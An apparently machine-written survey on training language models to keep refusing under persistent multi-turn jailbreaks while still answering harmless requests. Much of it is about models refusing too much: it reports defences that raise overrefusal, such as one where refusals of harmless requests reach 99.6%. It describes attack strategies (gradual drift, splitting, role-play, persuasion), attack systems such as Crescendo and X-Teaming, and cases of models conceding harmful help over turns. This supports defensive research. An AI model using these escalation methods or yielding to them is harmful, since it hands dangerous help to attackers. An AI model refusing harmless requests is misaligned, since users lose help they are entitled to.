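# Training AI Models to Keep Refusing Under Persistent Multi-Turn Attack Without Refusing Harmless Requests

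## What it means for a refusal to hold over a long conversation

A language model refuses when it declines to give harmful help. It may decline entirely or give a safe partial answer, such as a general explanation without the dangerous details. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions or phishing emails, and leading models mostly do so when the request is made openly in one message. Some of these models give the help later if the user persists, or spreads the goal over a conversation in which no single message looks harmful. Researchers call either approach a multi-turn attack, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

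A refusal holds if the model keeps declining the harmful request in every reply, however the person approaches it. A model that refuses everything would pass every attack test, so the model must also keep answering people whose requests are harmless. Refusing a harmless request is called overrefusal, and the share of harmless requests that a model answers is called its benign compliance.

### How developers train refusals

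After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever it is given and does not consistently refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse later, usually in stages.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests, obtain a good answer to each, and adjust the model to make that answer more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI gives a reasoning model the request together with the written safety policy, records its reasoning and answer, and uses a judge to filter out unsafe answers. It then trains on the request without the policy, so that the new model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. A judge is a model or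 rule that determines whether a request or an answer is harmful and whether an answer counts as a refusal. Nearly every training method and test in this field depends on one.

Good answers alone give the model little information about where refusing should stop. Preference training adds a contrast. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example is a request x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and training lowers the quantity

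−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before, σ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β a constant. The quantity falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. For a harmful request the refusal goes in the better place. For a harmless request developers can reverse the order, with a helpful answer as y⁺ and an overrefusal as y⁻. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, does this on a large scale: 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for one model came from harmless requests. The effect can be big. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, a model that had gone through SFT on the gold-standard data alone wrongly refused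 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding DPO brought this down to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test.

Reinforcement learning does without fixed answers. The model writes its own, a judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues give each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and use the product as the reward:

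r = h · s

An answer that plainly breaks the policy has s = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal may have s = 1, but if its h is only 0.2, its reward is also 0.2. The model gets a higher reward by explaining why it declines and offering a safe alternative.

The choice of training method changes how refusal works inside the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared SFT, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and a preference method on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components or reduce the model's general ability, and that developers could correct with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three.

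### What training on single requests leaves uncovered

In the DPO formula x is a fixed request. A model in use answers something else, namely the whole conversation so far. At turn t this history is

hₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

where the u's are the user's messages and the a's are the model's own replies. The attacker writes one half of it and the model writes the other, so the histories that come up depend on who is attacking and on how the model has behaved up to that point. A fixed set of training requests contains neither.

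*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, two models can have identical preference loss on the training examples while one is safe at every turn of a conversation and the other is unsafe at every turn. The proof does not assume that the training requests resemble later conversations, so it does not show how large the gap in safety will be in practice. It does mean that a low training loss alone is no evidence that a model will stay safe throughout a conversation.

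Some direct evidence on how far refusals decay comes from small and medium-sized open models. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B by having a second copy of each model play a user who persistently pursued a harmful goal. Depending on the model and the goal, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. For the shorter conversations, they followed all 2,048 paths through a tree in which each side wrote two alternatives at every step, with ten repetitions. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and goal.

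The simulated user needed only to persist. After roughly the thirtieth or fortieth message, the judge mostly scored the user's messages as milder than at the start, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. The harmfulness of the latest message therefore cannot explain the whole decline. The model's earlier concessions, which it rereads at every turn, are a plausible cause. Salmani and Lewis rightly caution that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim, and that their design does not separate the length of a conversation from its contents. The study is good evidence that the decay happens but poor evidence of how common it is, because it used a single automated judge and only two harmful goals. One of those goals was medical advice, where judges can easily differ.

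In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked inside the model for the reason such attacks work. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations, and it distinguished harmful from harmless answers to single requests with over 99% accuracy. They then applied it to five conversations in which Crescendo, a well-known method of gradual escalation, had drawn a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from a version hardened against single-prompt attacks. They kept each harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns they included before it. As they included more turns, the classifier generally marked fewer of the words in the same answer as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

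They then hid the model's earlier replies from it. In some conversations the harmful signal partly returned, which suggests those replies had helped weaken it. In others it hardly changed, and the user's messages seem to have been responsible. Five conversations and one style of attack are limited evidence, and the classifier may be detecting some other difference between single requests and dialogues. Still, this is a plausible explanation of why defences trained to recognize harm in single requests miss it in conversations.

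### Adaptive attackers and their strategies

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, describes the attack as a loop. The attacker has a harmful goal and a limit of N turns. At each turn, the attacker revises the strategy based on the conversation so far, writes a message and reads the reply, and a judge scores the result against the goal. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold at any turn up to N. An attacker who changes approach in response to the model's replies or the defence in use is adaptive, unlike one who follows a fixed script. The survey's controlled tests suggest that success depends more on how deliberately the attacker organizes the goal across turns than on matched increases in conversation length or the number of queries.

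The general pattern by which a conversation moves from harmless to harmful content is its escalation strategy. Four patterns recur in catalogues such as *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks:

- In gradual drift, the attacker opens on a harmless topic and moves towards the goal in small steps, each a natural continuation of the last reply.
- In splitting, the attacker divides the goal into parts that look harmless separately and puts the answers together afterwards, sometimes across several conversations.
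- In role-play, the attacker gives the model or the user a part in some scene, so that the harmful content arrives as part of the fiction.
- In persuasion, the attacker appeals to authority, urgency or sympathy to make the request seem justified.

The first message of a multi-turn attack often contains nothing that a safeguard checking one message at a time could detect. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the whole conversation, and for more than 70% of the attacks, there was not enough evidence to refuse until the second turn or later.

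Because attackers adapt, a fair test of a defence includes held-out attacks, which are of a kind that researchers kept out of the defender's training. Holding out individual conversations is not enough, because a model trained on hundreds of role-play attacks may withstand another just by recognizing role-play. If a model withstands persuasion without having been trained on any, it has learnt to resist more than the kinds of attack it saw in training.

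### Human testers against the defences of 2024

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain harmful help. Researchers normally count a whole conversation as a successful attack if any reply in it is harmful, even if the model refused nine times before that reply. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) applies the same rule to the 98,626 conversations in its training data.

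By 2024, several defences had brought the ASR of automated single-prompt attacks close to zero. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, had experienced human testers attack four of them. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 240 harmful tasks. Up to three testers attempted each task through an ordinary chat window, with 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and an automated judge both confirmed it. All four defences protected the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

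| Defence | ASR, automated single-prompt attacks combined | ASR, human testers over many turns |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (its developers' own figure) | 70.4% |

The middle column counts a task as broken if any one of the automated attacks broke it. DERTA was not strong by that standard, though each attack alone succeeded only 16–35% of the time. The change is drastic for the other three. Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them took more than one turn.

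This comparison replaced both programs with people and single prompts with conversations, and the Scale AI team warn against treating the columns as like-for-like. The 92% doesn't show which change mattered, because the testers were free to use several turns and nobody asked them to try the same tasks in one. The study does establish that a near-zero ASR on single prompts is a poor guide to what a patient person can get. The team link the weakness to training, noting that developers often train refusals on short, single-turn exchanges. Models in public use still fail over several turns in 2026.

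### How risk adds up over turns

Li and colleagues, in the *TRACE* paper, define the expected trajectory risk of a conversation of T turns as a sum:

R(T) = Σₜ Pr(reply aₜ is unsafe given the history hₜ), for t = 1, …, T

with each term averaged over the histories that the attacker and the model produce between them. R(T) is the expected number of unsafe replies. It is also a ceiling on the any-turn ASR, because the chance that at least one reply is unsafe can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. A developer who could keep R(T) below 1% would have an ASR below 1% too.

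A floor comes from the same paper. Suppose that at every turn, as long as nothing has gone wrong yet, the chance of an unsafe reply is at least p. Then the model gets through any given turn safely with probability at most 1 − p, and through all T turns with probability at most (1 − p)^T. Hence

Pr(some turn fails) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^T

The turns need not be independent, because p is the minimum chance of failure on each turn given whatever came before. With p = 2%, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, for 20 turns and about 64% for 50. To keep the chance of a failure in a 20-turn conversation under 1%, p can be at most about 0.05%, or one failure in 2,000 turns. A rate that low is hard to measure, because testers would need about 6,000 turns in a row without a failure to be 95% confident of it, and the result would apply only to the attacker they had used.

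The calculation's weakest assumption is that p stays above some fixed level. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a small pilot of 15 conversations, each up to ten rounds long, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, three leading models of early 2026. Three judges scored each reply from 1, a hard refusal, to 5, a complete and directly usable answer, and a reply counted as a failure if its median score was at least 4. Four conversations failed, three in the first round and one in the second. The other eleven never failed, and their scores tended to settle into refusal as the rounds went on. If a model does become more resistant after its first refusals, p falls towards zero and the assumption is wrong. Fifteen conversations are too few to show this. The eleven without a failure account for roughly 85 rounds after the second, and even with a steady failure rate of 2% per round,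 there would be about a one in six chance of seeing no failures in those rounds. Salmani and Lewis saw the opposite trend in their open models, but they continued each conversation after its first unsafe reply, so their later figures mix new failures with the effects of earlier ones.

The same arithmetic makes published ASRs hard to compare. A model with a constant 2% risk per turn has an ASR of about 10% after five turns and 33% after twenty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not directly compare multi-turn results because the studies differ in their harmful tasks, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends reporting the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the safety system, whether the conversation restarts between trials, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker has to complete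 a harmful task.

### The other half of the requirement

A defence that lowers ASR can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which attack tests do not measure. Ma and colleagues tested SAGE, an existing defence that relies on added instructions and needs no retraining, on Llama-3-8B. The ASR of one strong multi-turn attack fell from 86.7% to 17.5%, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 16% to 99.6%. Scale AI's testers, whose job was to break the models, also noticed this problem. One wrote that, as a user, they would not want to use any of the defended models, which in their opinion were all too safe.

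Researchers measure overrefusal with sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest, OR-Bench and PHTest (all listed in *When History Overrides Intent*, 2026). Harmless conversations can also resemble attacks. A student who asks ever more detailed questions about a chemical reaction follows the same pattern as an attacker using gradual drift. To limit false alarms, the detector study with the 98,626 conversations included harmless dialogues of this kind, with rising complexity and polite follow-up questions. Some developers now report refusals of single harmful requests, overrefusal and multi-turn behaviour separately, as Anthropic does in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

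Researchers disagree about how to train a model to keep refusing under persistent attack while still answering harmless requests. The most direct proposal is to train on recorded attack conversations, with good answers at the turns where earlier models gave in. Advocates of self-play expect any fixed collection of attacks to become outdated, so they use reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender against each other, which changes the attacks as the defence improves. The *TRACE* method (called TRACE-Erasure below because an unrelated method has the same name) starts from the observation that very different conversations can end in similar harmful answers. It trains the model on single requests to make those answers unlikely whatever came before. Others, including Ma and colleagues, don't rely on trained refusals alone and add safeguards around the model that follow the whole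 conversation and can end it.

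## The case for training on recorded attack conversations

Supporters of training on recorded attacks think that models fail over several turns largely because their refusal training used single, openly harmful requests. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, attribute the problem to gaps in what safety training covers. During its initial training, a model learns how harmful subjects connect to harmless ones, such as the people involved, the books about them and the laws that regulate them. Safety training then covers only the harmful requests, so an attacker can reach the same content by asking about related harmless subjects. These questions lack the strange wording or encoding of many single-prompt attacks. On this view, the model mainly lacks examples of such conversations, which developers can add to its training data.

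### How an attack becomes a training example

The basic method starts with a list of harmful goals. An attacker model pursues each goal in a conversation, and a judge reads the replies and marks the turn at which the help becomes harmful. The researchers replace the reply at that turn with a refusal or a safe answer and keep everything before it. The finished example contains several harmless questions with ordinary helpful answers, then the question that drew the harmful reply, then the refusal or safe answer.

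SafeMTData, an early set of attack conversations, has 1,680 dialogues. Ren and colleagues made it with their own attack, ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful goal through people and things related to it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *X-Boundary* that the dataset's harmful goals come from the training data of an earlier defence, filtered to remove any overlap with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test tasks.

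SFT can use these dialogues directly, with the whole history hₜ as the input instead of a single request. DPO also needs a worse answer for each history, so Lu and colleagues asked a DeepSeek chat model SafeMTData's questions and kept the replies that a classifier marked as harmful.

Both methods mixed one part attack data with two parts ordinary instruction data. Without the ordinary data, a model could lower its loss just by learning that long conversations end in refusal. Mixing does not always protect a model's other abilities, though. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on SafeMTData plus ordinary data, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70% to 33%. Llama-3.1-8B lost only two points with the same training.

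Rahman and colleagues also thought that SafeMTData was too small and too uniform. In their attack system, X-Teaming, one component plans a persona, a setting and an approach, and another conducts the conversation. A third scores every reply from 1 to 5, and a fourth rewrites the attacker's message when the score drops. They ran the system on 10,000 harmful behaviours from 13 risk categories and replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks with refusals. The resulting dataset, XGuard-Train, has about 30,000 conversations with an average of five turns. X-Teaming's plans for the same goal scored 0.70 for diversity, compared with 0.28 for ActorAttack's.

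They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 of these conversations, again with ordinary data. X-Teaming's ASR was 80.5% on a version trained on the ordinary data alone and 22.6% on the XGuard version. The ASR on the XGuard version rose to 52.2% when they gave the attacker its full budget of 50 plans per goal and ten turns per conversation, so much of the apparent protection depended on the attacker stopping before it had used that budget.

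The same experiment led to the main objection to this approach, that a finite set of conversations covers only the attack strategies in it. The SafeMTData version of the model had an ASR of only 8.9% against ActorAttack, but X-Teaming succeeded against it far more often than against the XGuard version. Rahman and colleagues concluded that SafeMTData had probably over-optimized the model for one attack. The criticism also applies to XGuard-Train, which is much larger and more varied, because all its conversations come from a single attack system.

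Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, object that existing datasets often lack detailed labels for individual turns. Their annotators read 2,177 attack dialogues, knowing the attacker's goal from the start, and marked whether each turn showed an intent to attack. For turns that did, they recorded one or more of 37 categories of harm and a severity from 0 to 10. Kuo and colleagues used these labels to train a separate moderator, but the timing of labels also matters when training the model itself. A label that comes one turn too late teaches the model to answer a question it should have refused, and one that comes too early teaches it to refuse a harmless question.

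### MTSA: new conversations in every round

One answer to the objection is to keep recording new conversations during training. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model and a target model (the defender) in rounds. This resembles self-play, except that each round collects a batch of new conversations and then trains both models on pairs chosen from it.

They first build an attacker. Starting from Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, they fine-tune it on dialogues in which the attacker writes out its thoughts about the target's last reply before it sends the next message. Of 400 synthetic dialogues they kept the 100 least similar ones, because an attacker trained on these gave the best combination of harmfulness and variety after a round of further training. Three rounds then follow, each with the same steps:

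1. The attacker holds conversations of up to five turns with the target, on 600 sampled harmful goals. Another 1,000 harmless prompts help preserve the target's ordinary abilities.
2. Where a reply was harmful, the researchers obtain an alternative. In the first round they have the reply revised under a safety instruction, because the target is still too unsafe to supply good alternatives itself. Later they sample several replies from the target.
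3. The two models continue the conversation from each alternative to its end, and a reward model scores the ending for both safety and helpfulness.
4. The alternatives with the best and worst endings become a training pair for the target. A similar procedure produces pairs of attacker messages, with a reward for unsafe replies and for variety.
5. Both models train on their pairs, and the next round starts with the updated models.

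Step 3 is unusual because many methods for multi-turn tasks train only the last reply and treat everything before it as fixed. Guo and colleagues object that this creates a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs in training differ from those in use. The earlier replies in a recorded conversation came from the old model. The trained model writes different early replies, so it faces conversation histories that were not in its training data. Harm also accumulates over a conversation. A model trained only to refuse at the end gets no signal about the concession at turn two that made the final request harder to refuse.

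The objective therefore values each reply by what happens afterwards. Let πₖ be the target model in round k, hₜ the history at turn t, and aₜ a possible reply. Let Qₖ(hₜ, aₜ) be the expected reward at the end of the conversation if the model gives that reply and then continues as πₖ would. The next model is

πₖ₊₁ = argmax over π of { E[ Qₖ(hₜ, aₜ) ] − (1/η) · E[ KL( π(·|hₜ) ‖ πₖ(·|hₜ) ) ] }

where replies aₜ come from π. The KL term measures how far the new model's distribution of replies has moved from the old one, and the constant η sets how cheap it is to move. The exact solution satisfies

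Qₖ(hₜ, aₜ) = (1/η) · [ log Z(hₜ) + log( πₖ₊₁(aₜ|hₜ) / πₖ(aₜ|hₜ) ) ]

Z(hₜ) is a normalizing factor that nobody can compute in practice, since it sums over every possible reply. But it depends only on the history, so it cancels when one subtracts the equation for one reply from the equation for another. Guo and colleagues then replace each Q with R, the reward of an ending that the two models actually reached from that reply. This leaves a loss they can compute:

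L = { (1/η) · [ log( πₖ₊₁(a|h) / πₖ(a|h) ) − log( πₖ₊₁(a′|h) / πₖ(a′|h) ) ] − [ R(end after a) − R(end after a′) ] }²

Suppose that η is 1, that a firm but polite answer at turn two leads to an ending worth 0.9, and that a small concession leads to one worth 0.3. The loss is zero when the new model has raised the odds of the firm answer relative to the concession by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. DPO would use only the fact that the firm answer was better, but this loss also uses the size of the difference, so a concession that usually turns out to be harmless produces only a small correction. However, a sampled ending gives a noisy estimate of the average. Guo and colleagues accept this because the usual alternative, a second model that predicts the reward, is often inaccurate in multi-turn problems.

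They tested each version of the target against the attacker from the third round. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4o rated a reply 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

| Target model | ASR before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50.5% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 24.0% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, hardly changed. MART, an earlier method that also alternates between training the attacker and the target but uses only single prompts, reduced the ASR to 48.5% and 36.5% on the same two models. This comparison favours MTSA because its targets had trained against earlier versions of the test attacker. Guo and colleagues also took the 200 test goals from AdvBench, which supplied 317 of the 2,073 goals in their training pool, so the targets may have already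 encountered some of them.

The comparison of MTSA with SFT, DPO and another preference method is a better check on the loss itself. MTSA had higher win rates over the original model than all three alternatives. It also needed about a third fewer training tokens than a last-turn method, but regenerating the endings made the total about a fifth larger.

New conversations do not necessarily contain new attack strategies. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker depends on hand-written templates and can't go beyond what its starting data covers. It also weakens in longer conversations. The average harmfulness of the replies it obtained peaked at 3.49 out of 5 on the third turn and fell to 2.15 by the eighth. A target that trains with this attacker gets little practice against someone whose attacks still work after twenty messages.

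### MUSE-D: training on the turns that lead to harm

MTSA measures how much a reply matters by continuing the conversation to its end. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does something similar on a larger scale with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node in the tree is a state of the conversation, and each branch is a move by the attacker, who can broaden the topic, split the goal into parts or reframe the request. After every reply, the search puts the original harmful question to the model in the context built up so far. GPT-4o scores the answer for safety from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 counts as a successful attack.

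The search has to divide its effort between moves that have worked and moves it has hardly tried. From a conversation c it picks the move m with the highest value of

W(c, m) / N(c, m) + λ · √( ln N(c) / N(c, m) )

where W is the number of successful attacks that went through that move, N counts visits, and λ is a constant. The first term favours moves with a good record. The second is large for moves with few visits and shrinks as the search explores them.

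The defence, MUSE-D, reuses these records. A turn's risk ratio, W/N, is the share of simulated attacks passing through it that succeeded, so six successes out of ten give 0.6. Yan and colleagues label a turn high-risk when its ratio exceeds a threshold, even if the reply at that turn contained nothing harmful. They give the threshold as 5, but the ratio cannot exceed 1, so the real cut-off is unclear. A model then rewrites the reply at each high-risk turn to be safer, and the rewrite and the original form a DPO pair. The training set also includes pairs from the ends of successful attacks. The loss is again ordinary DPO, but the choice of turns is new, and it lets the model learn to steer away before anyone has asked for something harmful.

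The training conversations were generated with Llama-3-8B as the target. On this model, the attack success rate (ASR) of the paper's own search-based attack fell from 36.0% to 3.5% with standard DPO and to 1.5% with MUSE-D. The ASR with DPO was already so low that training on the risky earlier turns had little room to improve it. The gap between the two methods was wider on Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on the same conversations. Its ASR fell from 78.5% to 54.5% with DPO and to 47.5% with MUSE-D. So most of the benefit came from training on attack conversations at all, and the earlier turns added a modest amount. MUSE-D slightly reduced conversational quality, lowering Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score from 7.14 to 6.71, compared with 6.96 for DPO.

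Intervening early is also risky for ordinary users. A turn can have a high risk ratio because many attacks pass through it, but many harmless conversations may pass through it too. The search covers only attacks, so the ratio doesn't measure how often a student or a nurse asks the same thing.

The method also depends heavily on its judge. *ShallowDefend* (2026) objects that in response-based training generally, a judge that selects or rewards training answers passes its errors on to the model, which may learn to exploit them. If a similar judge then scores the tests, the results can hide the problem. MUSE is open to this objection because GPT-4o both guided the search and scored the final attacks. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of three human annotators on 500 replies and found 88.8% agreement. That is respectable, but it means they disagreed on about one reply in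 nine, and an ASR of 1.5% is well below that disagreement rate. Yan and colleagues also note that their data are static and suggest repeated adversarial training as a next step.

### TRACE-Reasoning: learning to judge intent

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *TRACE*, doubt that more conversations of this kind would be enough. They think existing multi-turn defences mostly learn to match new conversations to the attacks in their training data, and so have no good way to tell an attack from a harmless conversation on the same sensitive subject. Their method, TRACE-Reasoning, still trains on recorded attacks, but also requires the model to write an assessment of the conversation before it answers.

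The assessment has four main parts and is hidden from the user, who sees only the answer. The model first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 cues such as claims of authority, gradual escalation, or using an earlier concession as leverage. It then makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and for a hostile one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Next it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines the action. At 1 or 2 the model answers fully (ALLOW). At 3, where the direction looks harmful but the current question does not yet require harmful content, it gives general help without operational detail (CAUTION). At 4 or 5 it refuses or redirects (DECLINE).

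Miah and colleagues require two separate readings because a model that reasons can still commit to a response too early. A sensitive word may lead it to refuse, or an innocent framing may lead it to help, and it may then use its reasoning to justify that choice. Ren and colleagues had already found that reasoning alone does not guarantee a safe response. Under their attack, OpenAI's o1-preview would recall the content policy in its reasoning and then plan the harmful answer step by step.

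#### The training data

Miah and colleagues generated the 4,000 attack conversations with five attack frameworks: Crescendo, ActorAttack, Chain-of-Attacks, ICON and X-Teaming. They used three different pairings of attacker and target models to vary the style. They took 300 harmful goals from two public benchmarks and kept 120 of them for testing. They also added 2,400 harmless dialogues on ordinary subjects and 600 on sensitive but harmless ones. They built each of the 600 from a single prompt that sounds dangerous but isn't, and wrote up to three earlier turns leading to it, so that the dialogue escalates like an attack but has no harmful goal.

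Each attack conversation yields one training example per user message, so a seven-turn attack gives seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference assessment for each example. Where it chose DECLINE, a safe refusal replaced the original reply; otherwise the original reply stayed. Training on the early turns of an attack therefore teaches the model to keep helping, whereas MUSE-D may rewrite the replies in those turns. On a sample of 200 examples, two human annotators agreed with each other about the action more closely (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) than either agreed with Claude (0.81 and 0.82).

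Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 12,500 examples from the attack and ordinary harmless conversations, which teaches the model to write the assessment and then the answer. The second stage, reinforcement learning on 5,700 examples, introduces the sensitive but harmless dialogues. Every batch in this stage mixes all three kinds of conversation in fixed proportions so that no update rewards refusal alone.

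#### GRPO

The second stage uses a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Reinforcement learning needs some baseline to determine whether a reward is good or bad for a particular prompt, since some prompts are easier than others. GRPO gets it by comparison. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, each receives a reward rᵢ, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

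Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if negative. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO does not need a second model to predict rewards.

Miah and colleagues use groups of eight and a variant called GDPO, which treats the parts of the reward separately:

Aᵢ = 0.3 · (Rᵢ^risk − mean R^risk) + 0.2 · (Rᵢ^cue − mean R^cue) + 0.5 · (Rᵢ^con − mean R^con)

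Their reason is that two answers can reach the same total in different ways, so a single total can hide differences. The formula as they give it does not avoid this, because it leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Without that division, it equals the weighted total minus the group's average total, which is ordinary GRPO without the division.

#### The reward

A format check comes first. If the assessment lacks a required field or the program cannot read it, all three parts of the reward are −2.

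R^risk compares the model's risk score with the reference score. An exact match receives +1. A score one point too high receives −0.2, and a score one point too low receives −0.4, because missing an attack is the more dangerous mistake. A score that is off by two or more points in either direction receives −1.

R^cue compares the lists of cues. With C correct cues, M missed ones, H invented ones and N in the reference list, it is

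R^cue = ( C − 0.5 · (M + H) ) / N

with a minimum of −1. A model that finds one of two cues and invents another gets zero. If the reference list is empty, the model earns +1 for also finding nothing and loses 0.5 for each cue it invents, again down to −1. This part directly discourages seeing manipulation in harmless conversations.

R^con has the largest weight and concerns behaviour. A fifth of it depends on whether the stated action follows from the risk score (+1 if it does, −1 if it doesn't). The other four fifths depend on whether the answer suits the reference action. A small judge model, Qwen3-8B, classifies each answer as a flat refusal, partial help or full help; as substantive or empty; and as harmless, borderline or harmful.

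| Reference action | The model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ALLOW | Substantive and harmless | ℓ |
| ALLOW | Substantive but borderline | 0.25 · ℓ |
| ALLOW | Empty but harmless | 0 |
| ALLOW | Empty and borderline | −0.5 |
| ALLOW | Flat refusal, or harmful | −1 |
| CAUTION | Harmless, without a flat refusal | ℓ |
| CAUTION | Borderline, without a flat refusal | −0.5 |
| CAUTION | Flat refusal, or harmful | −1 |

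The factor ℓ rises from 0.7 towards 1 as the answer approaches the length of the reference answer. Without it, the model increasingly gave short replies with almost no content, because these were unlikely to be penalised for harm. The model is penalised as much for refusing a harmless request as for giving a harmful answer to one.

For DECLINE, each of the three classifications is converted to a number between −1 and +1, and the reward is their average. A flat refusal that is empty and harmless gets +1. If an attacker's fictional framing fools the judge into calling a full answer harmless, the answer still scores −1 for being full and −1 for being substantive, so its reward is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3, or about −0.33.

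This protects against a single error by the judge, but it gives no reward to a reply that withholds the dangerous part and offers useful, safe information instead. Such a reply would count as partial, substantive and harmless, and would score (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0, even though the model is instructed to offer a safe alternative where one exists. By contrast, the reward that Yuan and colleagues describe for GPT-5 favors such replies.

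#### Results and what reasoning adds

Miah and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 120 reserved goals. Averaged over the five attack frameworks in the training data, the ASR fell from 79.0% to 27.8% after SFT and to 12.5% after reinforcement learning. The full recipe lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 83.5% to 12.5%. The model stayed about as willing as before to answer harmless requests, and the ASR also fell on two attacks absent from its training.

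The clearest comparison with plain imitation uses X-Teaming, which was in both models' training data. A Llama model trained on 20,000 XGuard-Train conversations had an ASR of 58.3%. TRACE-Reasoning, with a pool of only 4,000 attack conversations, had 38.3% after SFT and 20.8% after reinforcement learning. The number of conversations is evidently not what matters most. But the models' training data also differed in the mix of attacks and the source of the harmful goals, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain is due to the reasoning.

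The assessments change over a conversation as the theory predicts. In attacks, the model flagged at least one cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while in harmless conversations the figure stayed near zero. When the hostile reading scored a middling 5 or 6, the action moved from DECLINE towards ALLOW as the score for the harmless reading rose. A model that had learnt only to recognize suspicious topics would have no score for the harmless reading to use. The assessments add an average of 251 hidden tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack.

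Reasoning about intent is meant to answer the objection about finite data by giving the model cues that different attacks share. An attack with new wording or a new story may still escalate gradually or include an odd sequence of questions that is hard to explain innocently. But the list of cues is also finite. Miah and colleagues accept that new strategies may fall outside it and recommend checking it periodically against new attacks. They also warn that an attacker who knows the list could write messages that avoid the cues, or try to manipulate the hidden assessment directly.

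## The case for training an attacker and a defender against each other

Once a model refuses every attack in a fixed collection, more training on that collection has little effect, but real attackers can still change their methods. Supporters of self-play therefore want the attacker to learn at the same time as the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual cycle, in which developers look for weaknesses in a finished model, retrain it on what they found and start again. The attacks fit a model that the developers are about to replace, so the defender learns to resist only old attacks. The OpenAI paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) also objects that models overfit to small collections of attacks.

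MTSA replaces its attacks only once per round, for three rounds. In self-play, both sides update after every batch of games. A disguise that worked against the defender at step 50 may fail at step 80, and the attacker then has to find another to keep earning reward.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu and colleagues first released their method, Self-RedTeam, in June 2025. They treat red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as a game between two players. The attacker A writes a prompt x, the defender D writes an answer y, and a reward model gives the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The attacker wants a low score and the defender a high one:

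min over A, max over D of E[ r(x, y) ], where A writes x and D answers it with y

The game is zero-sum, since every point the defender gains is a point the attacker loses.

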